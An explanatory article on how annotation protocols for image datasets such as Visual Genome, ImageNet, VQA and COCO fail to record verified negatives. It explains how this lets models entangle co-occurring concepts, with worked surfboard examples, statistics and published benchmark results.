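# How annotation workflows leave concepts entangled when negative cases are never labeled

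## How a missing negative merges two concepts

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, people label examples and a model learns to predict the labels. For example, an annotator records that a photograph shows a surfboard, and after enough labeled photographs, the model can usually label new ones. Whoever runs the project writes an annotation protocol that specifies what annotators see, what they have to answer and in what form, what they earn, and how someone checks their work. Many image classifiers learned from labels of this kind. Language models depend on a related method, in which people record which of two answers they prefer.

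Annotators mostly record what is present. A person tagging beach photos will type "surfboard, sea" for one picture and "sea" for the next, but will seldom add "no surfboard". A verified negative is a record that someone checked for a concept and found it absent. If nobody records anything about the concept, its label is blank. The concept may be absent, the annotator may have missed it or thought it not worth mentioning, or the protocol may never have required a check.

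Two concepts become entangled when they nearly always appear together and no labeled example shows one without the other. A model can then treat them as a single concept without performing worse in training or on the test.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose a team wants a surfboard detector and collects 1,000 photographs with these contents:

| | Sea | No sea |
|---|---|---|
| Surfboard | 480 | 0 |
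| No surfboard | 40 | 480 |

Nobody thought to photograph a surfboard away from the water, so that cell is empty.

The rule "surfboard if sea" ignores boards altogether. It is right for 960 pictures and wrong for the 40 empty seas, so it scores 96%. Testing will not expose this flaw, because teams normally hold back a random slice of the same collection as their test set. That slice has roughly the same proportions, so the rule scores about 96% there as well.

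A contrast case would expose it. This is an example that closely resembles another but differs in the concept at issue, so it needs a different label. It could be the same car with a board strapped to its roof, or the same beach after the surfers have gone home. Several such cases built around a test example make a contrast set, which shows where a model's answers switch between yes and no. If the team pools 20 examples of surfboards on car roofs and 20 of empty seas, the rule gets all 40 wrong.

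Blank labels make things worse. Suppose somebody had checked the 480 pictures with neither board nor sea, which show streets and kitchens, but the seaside pictures had only the tags their photographers typed. The 40 pictures of empty sea then have no surfboard label either way, so the training code skips them. The rule now scores 960 out of 960, even though the folder still contains the 40 pictures that were the only evidence against it.

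It would be natural to conclude that the team should go back and verify the 40. That helps, but only with half of the problem, because a third rule is in play:

| Rule | All 1,000 labeled | 40 empty seas skipped | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfboard if sea | 96% | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| Surfboard if board and sea | 100% | 100% | 20 of 40 |
| Surfboard if board | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 |

Verifying the empty seas rules out the first rule and leaves the second one, under which a board counts only with water around it. Separating the second rule from the third takes surfboards on dry land, and the team has none. (From the side of the other concept, this too is a missing negative: a surfboard picture with the label "no sea".)

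The collection contained 480 negatives, but they were no use here because a kitchen differs from a surfing photo in everything at once. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) measured how much the choice of negatives can matter. Their networks saw a row of three panels that followed some relation, such as a rising number of shapes, and had to complete a second row by picking one of four panels that applied the same relation to something else, such as line color. One training regime used random wrong panels. In the other, each wrong panel completed a different relation, so all four choices looked sensible and only the first row showed which was correct. On new pairings of domains, with the harder kind of wrong answer, the second regime gave 83% accuracy and the first 58%. The researchers then hid the first row, which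 ought to make the puzzle unsolvable. With random wrong panels, a network still reached 97%. With contrasting ones, it reached 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

### The same four cells in real data

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, sorted the pictures in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with marked objects, into these four cells for many pairs of objects. Their best-known pair is tennis rackets and people. In pictures with people, a classifier they trained on COCO found 86.6% of the rackets, compared with 41.2% in pictures without people. When they covered the people but not the racket, the classifier's answer changed 63% of the time.

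The errors ran almost entirely in one direction, though. The classifier rarely reported a racket when a picture showed a person without one; its false-positive rate was only half a percentage point higher than in pictures with neither. The contents of COCO probably explain this. People appear in 54% of its pictures and rackets in 3%, so it has many pictures of people without rackets. But 99% of the racket pictures include a person, which leaves very few of rackets without people. The classifier therefore behaves much as in the middle row of the table above.

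Newer models that take both images and text can miss an object outside its usual setting and report one that isn't there when the setting is present. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in odd places such as a warehouse. The model also reported a nonexistent hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognition of COCO objects fell from 88.0% to 67.6% when the misleading cue was absent. The researchers chose the cue with the largest gap for each object, so the figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which tests for the same fault with artificially altered images, also found it in mainstream models, to varying extents.

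Correlation does not always cause this merger. Plumb and colleagues took 13 pairs of COCO objects and built training sets of 2,000 pictures, varying how strongly the objects in each pair were correlated. For 5 of the 13 pairs, accuracy on balanced data barely fell even near the highest correlation. At the highest setting, 97.5% of pictures with one object also had the other, which still left 25 pictures in each mismatched cell, where one object appears without the other. They did not run the experiment with those cells completely empty. The classifier also relied on people to detect toothbrushes, even though toothbrush pictures in COCO contain a person about as often as other pictures do. So an empty cell allows two concepts to merge but does not force them to, and something else, perhaps which object is easier to see, also affects the outcome.

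### What the labels leave open

Let a be 1 if a picture shows a board and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the sea. A very simple model computes a score, w1·a + w2·b, and labels the picture "surfboard" when the score is high enough. In the 960 pictures left after the blanks are skipped, a always equals b, so the score is (w1 + w2)·a. Training can push the sum w1 + w2 to 1, but these pictures can't determine the individual weights. The weights (1, 0) describe a board detector, (0, 1) a sea detector, and (3, −2) no sensible concept, yet all three give identical scores on every picture. For a board on a car roof, the score is w1 alone, which could have any value.

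Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable because different weights predict exactly the same observations, so no number of observations can show which weights are correct. The result therefore depends on the training method. A common method adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and among weights that sum to 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest penalty. The resulting model merges the two concepts, giving a board without sea and a sea without a board the same middling score.

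Restoring the 40 empty seas, with labels, lowers the correlation r between a and b from 1 to about 0.92. In linear regression, correlation between two inputs multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²), compared with uncorrelated inputs. The factor is 1.3 at r = 0.5, about 7 for the thousand photographs, about 10 at r = 0.95 and about 50 at r = 0.99, and it has no finite value at r = 1. Since variance shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, estimating each weight at r = 0.95 as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs takes roughly ten times as many pictures. For deep networks, which are not linear regressions, these factors indicate only the trend.

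This calculation also assumes that the separate contributions of boards and sea add up. If a term w3·a·b is added for the two together, the 40 empty seas no longer suffice. They fix w2 at 0, and the surfing pictures fix w1 + w3 at 1, but neither determines w1 and w3 individually. The model detects boards if w1 = 1, but only boards in front of the sea if w3 = 1. Distinguishing these two cases requires a picture from the empty cell, which would show a board without the sea.

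Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) state in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that, without extra assumptions, no neural network can disentangle two concepts that are completely correlated in the data. In theory, a couple of examples where the concepts diverge are enough, but in practice it takes more. They generated sentences with known properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, and increased the correlation between the two. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept off a network's internal activity. The probes' performance was stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse above it. One rival method was stable up to 1.0, but it learns from the differences between paired sentences in which concepts shift, which requires an extra assumption about the data.

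### Why more pictures of the same kind do not help

If the photographers only go to beaches, even ten million pictures will include no surfboards on car roofs. If such pictures are merely rare, at one in 10,000, a thousand pictures will probably include none and a million will include about a hundred. Collecting more pictures raises the count but leaves the share at 0.01% in both the training set and the test set. A model that gets every one of these rare pictures wrong can therefore still score 99.99%.

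Text datasets also have such holes, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call systematic gaps in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They cite a well-known dataset for which annotators wrote sentences that follow from a given sentence or contradict it. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in the examples where one sentence follows from the other, in either the training set or the test set. A model can use that pattern to score well on the test set without understanding either sentence.

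In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the effect of data quantity by training image networks from scratch on simple pictures with two labeled properties, such as color and shape. In one test, each property had three values, and each value of one appeared with exactly one value of the other, as in the surfboard example but with three pairs instead of one. Even after the training set was quadrupled, for example from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures, accuracy was 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. Training on more varied combinations did help, and once the data covered more than three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest rose above 90% in most of their datasets.

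A bigger model doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a test on synthetic data that contained misleading correlations but no factual errors. The correlations led to false answers that persisted as the models grew, and methods that look for low confidence failed to catch them. Scale is also unlikely to help much with captioned pictures from the web because of reporting bias, the gap between what is true of a scene and what people choose to say about it. Nobody captions a photo of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots". In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a web collection of some two billion image-text pairs, contain a real negation. Collecting more captions does not change the habits behind that figure.

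### Learning from positive examples alone

A missing negative can provide some evidence, though the discussion above treats it as providing none. Children learn what "dog" means without anyone listing the things that are not dogs, and a plausible statistical account explains how they could do so.

Suppose someone picks examples at random from a concept. If the concept covers N possible pictures, each has a probability of 1/N, and n independent picks have a probability of (1/N)ⁿ. A narrow concept that fits the examples therefore makes them more probable than a broad one does, and the ratio grows with every example. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. In the surfboard collection, 520 pictures show the sea and 480 of those show a board, so random picks from "sea" would show an empty sea about one time in thirteen. Thirty positives that all show boards are 11 times as probable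 if the concept is "surfboard" as if it is "sea". After a hundred, the ratio is about 3,000. A learner who knows that empty seas exist can therefore discard "surfboard if sea" without any verified negatives.

The same reasoning fails when no picture shows a surfboard without the sea. "Surfboard with sea" covers fewer cases than "surfboard", so if every positive shows the sea, the size principle favors the narrower, wrong rule, and more strongly with each new picture. That inference would be sound if the positives were sampled from surfboards everywhere. If the photographers only went to beaches, the lack of surfboards on car roofs reflects where they went and carries no information about surfboards.

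People seem to grasp that what examples show depends on how they were selected. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) showed 100 students the same 20 small birds, all with an invented property called plaxium blood, and varied only the explanation of how the birds were chosen. Some students heard that the expedition had time to sample only small birds, and others that it had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The second group was less willing to extend the property to other animals, and rightly so, because a plaxium-positive lizard could have appeared in that sample and none did. Adding five animals without plaxium sharply narrowed the first group's guesses but hardly changed the second's, so explicit negatives had the most effect where the sampling could never have produced a counterexample. In a second experiment, with rocks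 on an invented planet, the two explanations made no clear difference after 2 examples but a large one after 6 and 12.

Positive examples can substitute for negatives if they are sampled from the concept itself, so that every kind of instance can appear, and if the learning method takes this sampling into account. Web photos of surfboards hardly meet the first condition. Ordinary classifier training does not meet the second, because it compares the predicted label with the given label one picture at a time and does not penalize a rule that fits the labels for being broad. Some statistical corrections for missing labels do take the sampling into account, but they require assumptions about which positives get labeled.

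### Composing a concept from parts learned elsewhere

The other reply is that a model need not see a combination to handle it. Kamath and colleagues accept this for colors. Black shoes and a black horse are approximately the same black, so a model that has seen enough black things and enough horses can combine the two, even if captions rarely mention black horses. Uselis and colleagues prove a version of the claim using the additive assumption from the algebra above, that a network represents each combination as the sum of a color vector and a shape vector. If these vectors are independent enough of each other, two combinations per value suffice to classify all the unseen ones correctly. When they tested large pretrained image models such as CLIP and DINOv2, the assumption held partially, with accuracy above 90% on some properties and well below that on others.

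The reply depends on earlier data that showed the parts in varied contexts. For surfboards that is plausible, since a web-scale collection surely includes boards in shops and garages. But even if a model has separate internal features for boards and water, the 960 photographs can't establish which one the label "surfboard" refers to, because both features match the label every time. Earlier training must also have tied the word to the right feature. The results of Hosseini and colleagues suggest that it often does so imperfectly. They found the bias already present in the image encoder, and telling the model in the prompt about the misleading cues made no meaningful difference.

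Some concepts do not compose the way colors do. Kamath and colleagues point out that "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", and they put negation in the same group. In their tests, adding data and parameters did not by default teach models to handle these concepts, but annotations that researchers had specifically requested did improve performance.

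## Choosing what annotators look at and ask about

The surfboard team lost its most informative pictures because the photographers only went to beaches. It could have lost the same evidence with a well-mixed collection if no one had been asked to check whether a board was missing. Either way, the negatives are lost before anyone writes a label, so checking the labels afterward cannot recover them. The published procedures for several well-known image datasets are detailed enough to show where this happened and why each procedure seemed sensible at the time.

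### Describing something new each time

Visual Genome is a collection of 108,249 everyday photographs that people had uploaded to the photo site Flickr. Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations*, wanted much denser labels than earlier datasets had. They hired more than 33,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The work went like this:

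1. A worker looks at a photograph, draws three boxes on it and writes a short description of each box.
2. Later workers see the seven most similar earlier descriptions and have to write something new. This continues until the photograph has 50 descriptions.
3. Software compares each new description with the earlier ones for that photograph, and also with the 100 commonest descriptions in the whole dataset. If the overlap with any of them reaches a threshold of 0.7, the worker has to write something else.
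4. Other workers go through each description and mark the objects it mentions. They then add attributes ("yellow") and relations ("behind"), taking these only from the text.
5. Three workers vote on whether each statement is correct, and it stays if at least two of them agree. Objects get a faster check instead of the vote.

The overlap score in step 3 is BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It takes the share of the new description's words that also occur in the old one, does the same for two-word and longer sequences, and computes the geometric mean of these shares. It lowers the score if the new description is shorter than the old one. With single words and two-word sequences, "the sky is blue" scores √(3/4 × 2/3) ≈ 0.71 against "sky is blue", just enough for a rejection. "Blue sky" scores 0 because the two phrases share no two-word sequence.

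Krishna and colleagues added the list of 100 so that phrases like "sky is blue" would not dominate the dataset. This only partly worked, since "blue sky" is still among the most common phrases in the finished data, possibly because of rewordings like the one above.

No step requires anyone to say what is absent. The vote can remove "the sky is blue" from a photograph with a gray sky, but it can't add the phrase to a photograph where nobody wrote it. A blank label for "blue sky" can have any of the usual meanings, or it can mean that somebody wrote the phrase and the software blocked it. The finished dataset does not distinguish these cases.

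The researchers had good reasons for this procedure. When they asked workers for relations directly, they mostly got easy, frequent ones, such as a man wearing a shirt. Workers who described a picture in their own words started with its most striking part, and the ban on repetition then made them describe less prominent parts. In COCO, all the captions of an elephant photograph tend to be about the elephant. Five random descriptions of a Visual Genome picture cover about four topics, compared with two or three for five COCO captions. The procedure also saves work, since one short text yields objects, attributes and relations.

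Only about 45% of the objects in Visual Genome are labeled with any attribute, although practically every visible object has a color, a size and a material. The missing labels on the other 55% mostly reflect what annotators chose to write.

The dataset also contains 1.7 million questions with answers, but these supply few of the missing negative labels. Workers had to begin each question with "who", "what", "where", "when", "why", "how" or "which", which ruled out yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog?". Later datasets such as VAW, LVIS and Open Images had annotators confirm absences.

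### One proposed class at a time

ImageNet's creators chose the classes first and then searched for pictures of each one. The best-known version of the dataset has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how they queried several search engines for each class, for example with "whippet" and "whippet dog", so the query already fixed the label that a picture would get. Workers then saw a grid of search results with a definition of the class, and selected every picture that contained it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), which repeated this task, used grids of 48 pictures. The instructions told workers to ignore clutter, which in practice included any other objects. A picture entered ImageNet if a convincing majority selected it.

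This approach is attractive because annotators don't have to keep 1,000 classes in mind. Checking every class in each of the 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers use for testing, would take 50 million judgments even with one annotator per picture. The training pictures would take more than a billion.

In a sense, this procedure produced verified negatives. If most workers passed over a picture in the whippet grid, they had looked for a whippet and not found one. Such a picture could be very useful, because a search for whippets also turns up greyhounds. But the creators used these judgments only to discard pictures. For the pictures they kept, the workers had confirmed one class and considered no others.

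Tsipras and colleagues tested what annotators would have reported if asked a different question. For each of 10,000 validation pictures, ten per class, they collected about 14 possible labels from the guesses of ten models plus the official label. Annotators first judged these labels one at a time, as in the original task. A new group then saw the most plausible labels for each picture together, usually fewer than five, picked one label for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one.

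Annotators accepted far too many labels when asked about them one at a time. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they selected some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when a picture showed a single object, they often accepted as many as ten classes. "Does this contain a whippet?" is a somewhat leading question, and a worker who doesn't know that greyhounds are a separate option has little reason to say no. Annotators who saw the options together chose substantially fewer labels for the main object, so the form of the question caused much of the confusion.

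The second task also showed that 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes, so the single label left out at least one class in each. For 650 of those pictures, most annotators thought the main object was something other than what the official label named.

One example is the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. Annotators tend to see the military uniform as the main object in these pictures, but models still predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the models exploit the fact that, in this dataset, uniforms are common in helmet pictures but helmets are rare in uniform pictures. If so, the models have partly entangled the helmet with the uniform. The labels do little to prevent this, because no helmet picture is labeled for the presence or absence of a military uniform.

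Researchers have since relabeled the validation set several times. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also showed raters several proposed labels at once, about seven per picture, because judging a label in isolation introduces biases. The most thorough attempt so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, who reviewed all 50,000 pictures with model suggestions on the screen. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 3.8% of the pictures showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and one third contained more than one class. Earlier relabeling efforts had put the share of pictures with more than one class between 11.0% and 21.6%.

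These figures vary, apparently because the number of objects counted in a picture depends on the protocol. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognizable only from context. They then asked only for objects that stand out on first viewing. This rule is more consistent, but a blank label in the new data can still mean that a small object was left out. They also acknowledge that the on-screen suggestions may have influenced annotators, so what the models miss could affect what people look for.

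### Questions from people who can see the answer

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. The standard dataset for this task, VQA, appeared in 2015 and has 614,000 questions about roughly 204,000 COCO pictures. Workers wrote each question while looking at the picture.

It seems natural to have annotators write questions about a picture they can see, because their questions will be specific, make sense and have an answer. The work is also cheap because each person can do it alone. Someone who wrote questions for random pictures would ask about things like clock towers in kitchens, and the answer "no" would be of little use, just as the kitchen pictures were of little use to the surfboard detector.

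People who see a picture ask about what is in it, so hardly anyone asks "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless they are looking at one. Researchers call this visual priming bias. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that a program that always answers "yes" to questions beginning with "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time, without using the picture or the rest of the question. For "Is there a clock", it is right 98% of the time. The dataset has almost no questions that mention a clock when the picture doesn't contain one, so a model can treat the mention of an object as proof that it is present.

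In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) measured the size of this effect in a sister dataset of clip-art scenes. Always answering "yes" to the yes/no questions was about 69% accurate. A network given only the question reached 78.9%, and their best network, which also had information about the scene, reached 79.2%, only 0.3 percentage points higher.

The bias can also favor "no". For the 22 questions that began with "are there leaves on", always answering "no" was 98% accurate. Many scenes had trees full of leaves, but people asked about leaves when the trees were bare, because they asked about what stood out, which was sometimes an absence. A model trained on these questions learns that a question about leaves means there are none, which is as wrong as the lesson about clocks.

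Some of the gaps came from the clip-art library rather than the questioners. The library contained no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no". As with the surfboards, the cell was empty because the pictures were missing, and better questions would not have filled it.

### Hiding the picture from the questioner

One remedy is to keep the questioner from seeing the picture. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) paired workers in a live chat. One worker saw only a caption and asked questions to imagine the scene, while the other saw the picture and answered. They could stop after ten questions. The first release contained 1.2 million question-answer pairs on about 123,000 COCO pictures.

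The balance of answers changed as expected: 61.4% of yes/no answers are "yes" in VQA, compared with 47.0% in Visual Dialog. The new negatives are also fairly good, because they concern things that could easily have been there. For example, someone who has read that an elephant is walking away from a pool will ask whether there are people around or whether this is a zoo. Some answers are "I can't tell", which separates an unanswerable question from a real absence, a difference Visual Genome has no way of recording.

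The method costs more because Mechanical Turk was not built for tasks that need two people at once. The researchers had to write their own chat system, pair workers quickly and deal with those who left halfway. When one worker left, they paid the other in full but discarded the conversation. They also tried showing the questioner a heavily blurred picture instead of a caption, but this produced questions nobody would ask in ordinary use, like "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?"

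Visual Dialog, however, only moves the selection to the caption, which another person wrote while looking at the picture. The questions usually start with the things the caption mentions, and an object stays unlabeled if the caption omits it and the questioner doesn't think of it.

An even split between "yes" and "no" doesn't force a model to use the picture either. When one of the researchers' models ranked 100 candidate answers, it put the human answer first 41.2% of the time from the question alone and 43.3% of the time with the picture. The data is only part of the reason the gap is so small, since models were weak in 2016 and some of the other candidates were probably acceptable answers. Still, the result fits Goyal and colleagues' point that a dataset can be balanced overall even when each answer can be guessed from its question. This happens if "Is there a clock" nearly always gets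 "yes" and some other question nearly always gets "no", so the answers to the same question have to vary.

### A similar picture with a different answer

The questions can stay the same while somebody looks for the missing pictures. Zhang and colleagues did this first with the clip-art scenes. To create a contrast case for each scene, they gave workers the scene and a question and asked them to flip the answer with as small a change as possible, such as moving the sun out from behind a cloud.

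They then counted how often a model answered correctly for both scenes in a pair. A model that ignores the scene scores zero because it gives the same answer twice. Their best network, which had scored 79.2% on the ordinary test, got 9.8% of the pairs right. After training on the balanced scenes, it got 34.7%.

Because photographs are hard to edit, Goyal and colleagues searched for existing ones instead. For each question in VQA, a worker saw the 24 pictures most similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new picture had to include a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million picture-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original VQA.

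The researchers tested three existing models on it, and one that read only the question. The last column shows the same models' results after training on a balanced set the same size as the original.

| Model | Original test | Balanced test | Balanced test, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| d-LSTM | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
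| MCB (winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% |

Most of the drop seems to come from guesses that no longer work. Some of it may come from the pictures in each pair looking alike, which makes the new test harder. But that similarity can't affect the model that gets no pictures, and it lost 6.8 points, about as much as the others. The drop was larger on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81.2% to 70.4% and HieCoAtt from 80.0% to 67.6%.

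Training on balanced data recovered only part of this. The share of pairs in which HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both pictures fell from 59.9% to 49.4%, and the share in which it got both right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%.

Grand, Szanto and colleagues (2018), in *On the Flip Side*, used the same data to train a network to find, among the 24 similar pictures, the one that a worker had chosen. The worker's choice was among the network's top five 54.9% of the time when it could use the output of a trained question-answering model, and 52.5% of the time when that model was untrained. Learning to answer the questions had evidently taught the model little about which differences between pictures matter. However, their question-answering model was fairly weak, and often more than one of the 24 pictures would have been a valid choice.

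VQA v2 is still in use, but models can answer many of its questions without the picture. *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned-up collection of tests from the company DatologyAI, puts the share at more than 70%. One example is "What color is the toilet?", since most toilets are white. The figure is inflated because a question counted as answerable if even one of 27 models got it right. When one model guesses "yes" and another "no", both questions in a perfectly balanced pair count. *HumanVQA* (2026) gives results for individual models on a different set of 960 multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was 49% to 60% without the picture and 57% to 94% with it. The best models clearly use the picture, but they could get much of their score on such a test without it.

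The hardest gap to fill in VQA v2 is the 22% of questions that never got a second picture because workers reported that none of the 24 candidates would do. Sometimes the object a question asked about was so small that the similar pictures didn't contain it. Other questions needed a rare combination, such as a banana that wasn't yellow for "What color is the banana?" Goyal and colleagues expected that showing more pictures would help somewhat, though not in every case, and would cost considerably more. COCO may not contain any picture in which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". For questions like that, somebody would have to take or make a new picture.

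## Writing the instructions

Annotators can create many useful negatives from pictures they already have. The 40 photographs of empty sea were already in the surfboard collection, and anyone looking at them could have written "no surfboard". Whether people write this down depends heavily on the instructions, which usually just ask them to describe the picture.

### Why descriptions leave out absences

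The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow unspoken maxims. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant and express themselves clearly. Kamath and colleagues use these maxims to explain what captions leave out. The caption "there are no parrots" from the earlier example would be true, but readers don't need it and would wonder why anyone had thought of parrots. Psycholinguistic research also suggests that negative statements take more effort to process than positive ones.

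The maxims allow negation when it answers a question. If a neighbor has lost a parrot and asks whether it is in the photo, "no parrots" is the right answer. Linguists call the question a speaker is answering, spoken or not, the question under discussion. A worker who captions photographs for an unknown reader has no such question to go by, and every picture lacks an unlimited number of things, so the worker has no obvious absence to mention first.

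Kamath and colleagues expect captions to also omit number, position, and what happens next, for similar reasons. People write "a group of cats" because counting six cats takes effort and few readers care about the number. They write "a cat and a dog" because "a cat left of a dog" overemphasizes the position and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. They also don't mention that a ball in the air will come down.

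Captions leave out most of what is in a picture. For *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015) used 500 photographs that other workers had labeled as completely as they could. The average picture had 8.04 main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that an object's absence from a single caption is weak evidence that the object is absent from the picture.

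### COCO's caption instructions

COCO has more than a million captions, most of them in sets of five per picture. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, give the full instructions that workers saw:

- Describe all the important parts of the scene and skip unimportant details.
- Do not start with "There is".
- Do not describe what may have happened earlier or may happen later.
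- Do not describe what a person might say.
- Do not give people proper names.
- Write at least eight words.

The rules were presumably meant to keep captions close to what the picture shows, which makes it easier to compare a program's caption with a person's. None of them forbids negation. A worker could write "A wide sandy beach without any surfers or surfboards", though not "There is no surfboard". But a missing surfboard is hardly an important part of the scene, so a worker who follows the first rule will leave it out. The third rule goes further and bans a whole category of facts.

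Chen and colleagues also modeled how people choose words. In their model, a person who sees a thing mentions it with probability p, and nobody mentions a thing that isn't there. They found that p is high for "elephant" and low for "bright". Suppose the values are 0.9 and 0.2. Five people would all fail to mention a visible elephant in one picture out of 100,000, but they would all fail to mention that a bright scene is bright in about a third of pictures (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A blank label is therefore much stronger evidence of absence for "elephant" than for "bright", which is why some training methods model presence and mention separately.

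### How rare negation is in training data

Kamath and colleagues looked for the four kinds of omitted information in the training data of three families of models. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on the web captions in LAION. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open models that answer questions about pictures, and their training data combines captions with other datasets. The researchers searched each collection for keywords such as "not", "left of", "before" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read 100 hits of each kind to see how many described something in the picture. For example, "under" in "jeans under $25" refers to a price, not a position. The table shows the estimated percentage of texts with a real instance, with COCO's captions for comparison.

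| Text | What the instructions requested | Negation | Counting | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | No instructions | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | Important parts, no past or future | 0.1 | 10.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Counts and positions | 1.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | Counts and positions | 3.2 | 16.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, far more often than any of the four. The figures for negation may be somewhat low because the search covered only "not" and "n't" and would have missed phrases such as "a street with no cars". *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a separate estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions used to train such models contain negation.

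How much the instructions matter is hard to tell from this table because the collections also differ in their pictures and in who wrote the text. Molmo's text has a lower rate of position language than COCO's, even though Molmo's instructions asked for positions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote much of the LLaVA text. It followed the request for counts and positions but often got them wrong, and the researchers did not count wrong statements.

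### One hundred pictures under four sets of instructions

To isolate the effect of the instructions, Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 random COCO pictures under four versions of them. Three were those used for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection made for Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. Participants earned $15 an hour and could write as much as they needed, with a minimum of eight words. The researchers counted by hand how many of the 100 captions for each version contained a real instance of each kind.

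| Instructions | Negation | Counting | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2 | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3 | 38 | 17 | 0 |
| PixMo | 12 | 43 | 21 | 1 |
| Written by the researchers | 52 | 39 | 14 | 44 |

Since the pictures were the same each time, the jumps from 2 to 52 for negation and from 2 to 44 for time must come almost entirely from the wording. They also show that people can easily write such sentences but normally don't. The differences between 14, 17 and 21 for position are small enough to be chance.

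Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking annotators for one kind of information does not elicit another. That mostly holds, since asking for counts and positions did not increase mentions of time. But the PixMo instructions, which did not ask for absences, produced 12 captions with negation, compared with 2 under COCO's, so asking for one kind of information may elicit some of another.

Requiring longer captions did not get people to mention absences either. The researchers had people caption 50 of the pictures again under COCO's instructions, this time with a minimum of 50 words. Counting appeared in 25 of these captions and position in 10, about double the earlier rates, but negation and time appeared in none.

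Almost half of the captions contained no negation even when annotators were asked to include one, and the annotators who did could choose which absence to mention. "The man is not smiling" satisfies a general request for something absent, but it doesn't tell a team whether the image contains a surfboard. A team that needs to know has to ask about surfboards by name, and a "no" is then a verified negative.

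### From captions to model performance

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether models do badly on the kinds of information their training data lacks. For negation, they cropped 800 objects out of photographs from VAW, one of the datasets with confirmed absences, and offered four captions for each, of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". Three of the captions named an attribute that the object had, so only the fourth was true. The other tests covered counting from 2 to 10, the relative position of two household objects, and whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 19 models.

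| Model | Negation | Counting | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 13.2 | 60.0 | 26.0 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.4 | 48.9 | 61.7 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 41.3 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 95.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.0 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

People got everything right. OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". A model that treats "not red" as "red" picks an attribute that the object has, which is always wrong on this test.

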